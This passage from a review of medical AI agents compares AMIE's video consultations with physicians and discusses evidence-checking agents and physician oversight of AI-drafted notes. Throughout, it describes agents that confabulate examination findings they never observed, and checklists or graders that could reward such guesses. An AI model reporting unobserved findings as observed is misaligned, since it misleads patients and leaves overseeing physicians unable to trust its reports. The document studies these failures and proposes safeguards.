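Fifteen professional actors played the patients in 100 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: with AMIE on video, with AMIE in a text chat, and with one of ten primary care physicians on video. Twenty other physicians then rated the consultations from the recording, the transcript and a questionnaire that AMIE or the physician had filled in after the call. They used a 20-point checklist for each case as well as general questions.

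| | AMIE on video | AMIE by text | Physicians on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and examination (case checklist) | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Whole case checklist | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Use of live video | 77% | 30% | 51% |
| Guiding the patient through an examination | 72% | 51% | 39% |
| Avoiding confabulation | 93% | 95% | 93% |

On video, AMIE did much better than the physicians at perception and examination, whereas AI co-clinician did worse than physicians in the earlier study. The two studies used different cases, physicians and checklists, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Nagda and colleagues say that their physicians often asked questions instead of having patients perform manoeuvres, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person. Part of AMIE's lead therefore reflects how much each side examined.

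The most revealing result for contextual completion is the text version's score of 41%, close to the physicians' 47%, even though it could neither see nor hear the patient. It could have earned many of the points legitimately by asking patients to try a movement and describe what happened, and one actor remembered it doing this. But the published checklist for a case of gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) also gives a point for noting that the patient is not in severe distress, which an agent could earn by assuming that the patient looked well.

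The general question about guided examination has a similar weakness. It asks raters to consider whether the doctor requested manoeuvres, "followed by verbal confirmation of findings". An agent that asked for a manoeuvre, missed the result and announced a likely one might appear to have both requested the manoeuvre and confirmed the finding.

Nagda and colleagues don't report a rate of unsupported examination findings. Their closest measure is the confabulation rating, which isn't specific to examinations. Their appendix lists it among the ratings for the management plan and doesn't give the exact question, so the rating can't show whether the Perception Agent reduced contextual completion.

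Unlike Shah and colleagues' study, the trial included a control group of patients whose complaint had already gone away, with two in each of five clinical areas. But Nagda and colleagues don't report separate results for these cases, so the most useful comparison is missing.

The raters' comments describe a knee examination in which "the patient demonstrated the left knee movements and not the right", and AMIE missed this. Nagda and colleagues don't say what it then concluded about the right knee. If it reported normal movement there, the finding was unsupported, even though AMIE had asked for the correct manoeuvre and the patient had moved a knee. A log entry saying "knee movement performed" would not have exposed the mistake, so the log has to record which knee was moved.

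AMIE also can't interrupt a patient who is doing a test wrongly, even when the error is visible on the video. It starts to reply only after the patient has spoken and then fallen silent.

### What the automated tests measured

Nagda and colleagues used 500 short tests to measure how much each component contributed. Team members acted 217 of them, and the other 283 used public videos of real people. In each test, the system received a short clip and some conversation and wrote one reply, which another Gemini model scored from 0 to 1. The Talker alone averaged 42%. Adding the Perception Agent raised the average to 58%, and the full system reached 59%.

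Almost all the improvement therefore came from the component that watches and listens. It helped most with signs that stay visible. Scores rose from 33% to 88% for the shape and swelling of the belly, and from 56% to 91% for eyelid problems. This is good evidence that a separate component can supply observations the Talker would otherwise miss. An agent with more real observations may have fewer gaps to fill, though the tests didn't measure whether it filled the remaining gaps with guesses.

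The system did very badly on fast movements, scoring 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary flicking of the eyes, and 24% on tremor. Suppose the 3% score means that the system detects nystagmus in 3% of patients who have it, and suppose it never reports nystagmus in anyone else. It would then report no nystagmus in 97% of patients who have it and 100% of those who don't. The negative likelihood ratio would be 97 ÷ 100 = 0.97, so a report of no nystagmus would barely change the probability that the patient has it.

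If an agent can't reliably detect nystagmus, its report of "no nystagmus" would be nearly worthless, even if it looked at the patient's eyes and logged the exact time. Labeling the finding "observed" would hide this problem. Developers could allow an agent to report a sign as absent only if it has reliably detected that sign in tests. For other signs, it should say that it couldn't tell.

The system scored 46% on tests of the patient's surroundings and equipment, which included asking for better light or clearer sound. It sometimes noticed that the sound was poor but didn't ask the patient to fix it. An agent that carries on after noticing a bad signal still has to say something about the examination, and the easiest thing to say is what it expected to find.

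Nagda and colleagues also ran longer simulated consultations, using the 20 cases from Shah and colleagues' study. The full system scored 87% on the case checklists, and the Talker alone scored 71%. But a language model played the patient by voice, and captions replaced the video. If the agent asked the patient to press on the belly, it might receive the caption "patient presses on their lower right abdomen while simultaneously wincing". Like other tests that supply findings in writing, this one can't show whether the agent keeps observation and inference separate on video.

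A smaller pilot had a different limitation. The model that scored it received only the transcript and the questionnaire, even when scoring perception and examination, so it could not distinguish findings the agent had seen from those the agent had made up.

Nagda and colleagues' list of skills includes a suitable check, "boundary tests" for findings that video can't provide, but their discussion of the results gives no separate score for these. They say that the 500 tests contained a limited number of adversarial examples, and suggest adding patients who perform manoeuvres incorrectly or whose words contradict what the camera shows.

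### Agents that collect evidence before concluding

Some medical agents search for evidence and check it before they give an answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedTRACE*, describe one that works from health records, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. It proposes several diagnoses, estimates whether it has enough evidence, and if not, uses a tool to examine part of an image, look up medical knowledge or extract findings from text. It stores each result with its source. A verifier then judges whether the result supports a diagnosis, contradicts it or is insufficient to decide, and the agent updates the probability:

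new probability of a diagnosis ∝ old probability × e^(η × (support − contradiction)).

Here η sets how strongly the evidence counts, and the agent rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. In one example, cloudy areas on an X-ray first suggested pneumonia. The agent then found an enlarged heart, no fever and a high level of a hormone that rises in heart failure. Its estimate of the probability of heart failure rose from 39% to 89%, multiplying the odds by about 13.

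MedTRACE gave the correct diagnosis in 81.7% of cases, compared with 77.5% for CARE, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. The rate of "unsupported diagnostic errors" fell from 11.5% to 8.3%. Lu and colleagues count only incorrect diagnoses whose chosen evidence doesn't match what experts had marked, so this rate would exclude a correct diagnosis based on an invented finding.

Much of the fall also comes from better diagnosis in general. If the rates are shares of all cases, about half of CARE's wrong diagnoses were unsupported (11.5 of 22.5 percentage points). If the same proportion of MedTRACE's wrong diagnoses (18.3% of cases) had been unsupported, its unsupported rate would have been about 9.4%. So fewer mistakes would explain about two-thirds of the improvement, and the rest suggests better use of evidence.

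The verifier might even favour a completed finding. It weighs evidence by the quality of the source and by whether different kinds of evidence agree. Crackles that an agent infers from a fever and a cough will agree with both. Consistency checks help against random errors but are much weaker against errors that fit the case, so the verifier has to rely mainly on checking the source.

*ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better when they search a patient's records themselves. The models answered each question twice, once from evidence that a benchmark's designers had selected and once by searching the full record with up to 22 tools. The score, F1, rewards finding right answers and penalises adding wrong ones. Searching raised the overall F1 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.5 to 2.5 points. On the text-only questions, GLM-5.2 did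 slightly better when it searched, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse. On the questions that also involved chest X-rays, Opus 4.6 gained 5.1 points and Kimi K2.6 gained 2.0.

The gains came from searching in several rounds. The same two models scored 1.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had to make all their requests at once than when each result could guide the next request. One question asked which medication a patient would receive next. The agent found that the patient had taken a blood thinner and was waiting for a CT report. It opened the report, found a large brain bleed and predicted a drug that reverses the blood thinner. The version that made all its requests at once never opened the report and predicted the blood thinner, which would be dangerous with such a bleed.

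This case shows how contextual completion can go wrong. The patient's history made the blood thinner a reasonable guess, but one more look showed that it was wrong. A video agent would follow the same principle if it treated "I haven't checked the arm yet" as a reason to do another test.

Examining a person is harder than searching a record. A database returns a row or nothing, and an agent can repeat the query and get the same result. A patient may move the wrong knee, stop too soon or misunderstand the request while the camera keeps sending images, so the agent has to decide whether the test took place before it can interpret the result. Neither MedTRACE nor ClinSeekAgent involves that decision. Both also largely treat clinical records as accurate, although Berdahl and colleagues found that many documented examinations were not confirmed by an observer.

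Adding a tool can introduce new errors if the agent trusts it too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tests this by asking a model about a medical image, giving it a false finding through an analysis tool, and measuring how often a correct answer becomes wrong. One version of the test also instructs the model to verify the tool's finding against the image. Developers could test a video agent in the same way by putting a false entry in its perception log and counting how often the agent repeats it without checking the video again.

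### Review by a physician

A physician could check an agent's findings before anyone acts on them. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes a Google study of this arrangement. The study's agent, g-AMIE, takes a patient's history by text chat but may not give individual medical advice. A second agent checks each reply and rewords it if it breaks that rule. After the chat, g-AMIE drafts a medical note, possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician edits these and decides whether to send the message.

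The researchers compared g-AMIE with primary care physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restrictions in 60 acted cases. Independent physicians didn't rate any of g-AMIE's consultations as definitely containing individual advice. This suggests that a second agent can enforce a clear rule by checking each reply, and a developer could also have it require a source for every finding. That might not work as well, because the agent can recognise medical advice from the words alone but would need to check the video to tell whether "your arm is weak" is true, false or unsupported.

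The supervising physicians preferred working with g-AMIE and accepted most of its messages to patients. A few of its notes contained confabulations, at a rate similar to that of clinicians misremembering what a patient had said. But the notes were long, which slowed the review, and the physicians found the work mentally demanding. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the full paper on the study, reports that g-AMIE's notes generally scored higher than the physicians' notes, except in the Objective section, where both groups of clinicians did better. Unsupported findings would usually appear in that section, but the ratings don't show that invented findings caused the lower score.

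The high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the supervising physicians relied on the drafts too much. They may have accepted the drafts because the drafts were good, or because approving a fluent draft was easier than questioning it. To tell which, researchers would have to plant false findings in some notes and count how many the physicians caught. Stutz and Harris don't report a test of this kind. In the Gold Coast trial, a doctor couldn't remember whether something in an AI-written note had happened, despite having been in the room. A physician who supervises a video agent has no memory of the examination to check the draft against.

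A reviewer's ability to catch an unobserved finding depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. In the g-AMIE study, the physicians had the transcript as well as the note, and the transcript of a text chat contains everything that passed between patient and agent. The transcript of a video consultation leaves out what was seen but not said. A reviewer who reads "right arm weak on testing" in a summary can't tell whether the patient performed the test, performed it badly or never moved. In the telephone consultation in *One note in three*, a reader of the note alone would have had no sign that the examination was missing.

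Having a physician watch every consultation would solve this but save little time. AMIE's video consultations lasted almost nine minutes on average, about as long as the physicians' own. If an agent attached a ten-second clip to each of six examination findings, a physician could check them all in a minute and would notice any finding without a clip. The physician would also need a list of what the agent had not examined, since the clips wouldn't show which tests it had skipped.

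Reviewing the record afterwards also comes too late to change what the agent has already told the patient. Under g-AMIE's rule, the patient hears no diagnosis until a physician has approved the message. A live video agent that says "your lungs sound clear" has already reassured the patient, even if a physician later deletes the finding. Shah and colleagues want clinicians to remain directly involved in decisions and are cautious about having them only monitor the system and step in when necessary.

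### What an agent should do when it can't tell

Some safeguards need no new technology. If a test fails, the agent can ask the patient to repeat it. If it fails again, or if video can't provide the finding, the agent can say so and arrange for someone else to do the examination. The table applies these steps to the earlier example of the 67-year-old man with suspected heart failure.

| What goes wrong | What the agent should do | What it should record if the problem remains |
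|---|---|---|
| His collar hides his neck | Ask him to open the collar and turn his head again | Neck veins not assessed |
| Yellow light makes his lips hard to judge | Ask him to face a window | Lip colour uncertain |
| Nobody has taken his pulse | Ask for a reading from a home monitor, if he has one | Pulse not assessed |
| His lungs need a stethoscope | Tell him that it can't listen to them | Lungs not examined, in-person examination needed |

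An open collar would help, but Nagda and colleagues rate raised neck veins among the signs that ordinary video conveys less reliably. If the result would change the man's treatment, the agent should refer him for an examination even if the view was fairly good.

Repeating a failed test can produce a real finding. When the myasthenia patient lowered both arms too soon, AI co-clinician asked for the full 30 seconds and got a result. But that is one example from a system that also invented findings, and no study has measured how often agents repeat a failed test when they should.

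A form can make it easier to report honestly that something wasn't observed. After each consultation, Nagda and colleagues' questionnaire asked for the sights and sounds that had informed the diagnosis, and allowed "N/A" if there were none. It also asked for any examinations that the doctor or agent considered necessary but couldn't perform remotely. With a space for missing examinations, the agent can record that one wasn't done, where a standard template would encourage it to enter a normal finding.

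Telling a model to report only what it observes is probably not enough. In Asadi and colleagues' experiment, most models invented images more often when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. Restrepo and colleagues told models to prioritize an X-ray over the text, which had hardly any effect. Both experiments used still images, but their results are a good reason to enforce the most important rules with software as well as prompts.

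The simplest such rule covers the one example that Shah and colleagues give. Software could block any claim to have heard crackles, or other sounds that need a stethoscope, unless the patient has a digital one connected to the call. It should still allow the agent to mention a cough or a wheeze loud enough for the microphone. The rule would need only a list of findings and the equipment each one requires, not a perception log or a physician. It would not prevent false claims about a weak arm or a tender belly, because checking for those requires only a camera and the patient's own hands.

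Referral has drawbacks too. An agent that sends everyone to a clinic will invent few findings but be of little use. In Shah and colleagues' study, the Talker without its Planner tended in that direction. In the trial of AMIE's video version, raters approved of its referral decisions in 91% of cases, compared with 83% for the physicians, a difference that could be due to chance.

A useful referral also lists what still needs to be checked. In Shah and colleagues' case of unstable angina, a heart condition that can lead to a heart attack, the agent insisted that the patient go to the emergency department but wouldn't say which tests should follow. For the woman with the cough, the agent could tell a clinic that nobody had yet listened to the base of either lung and ask for that exam the same day.
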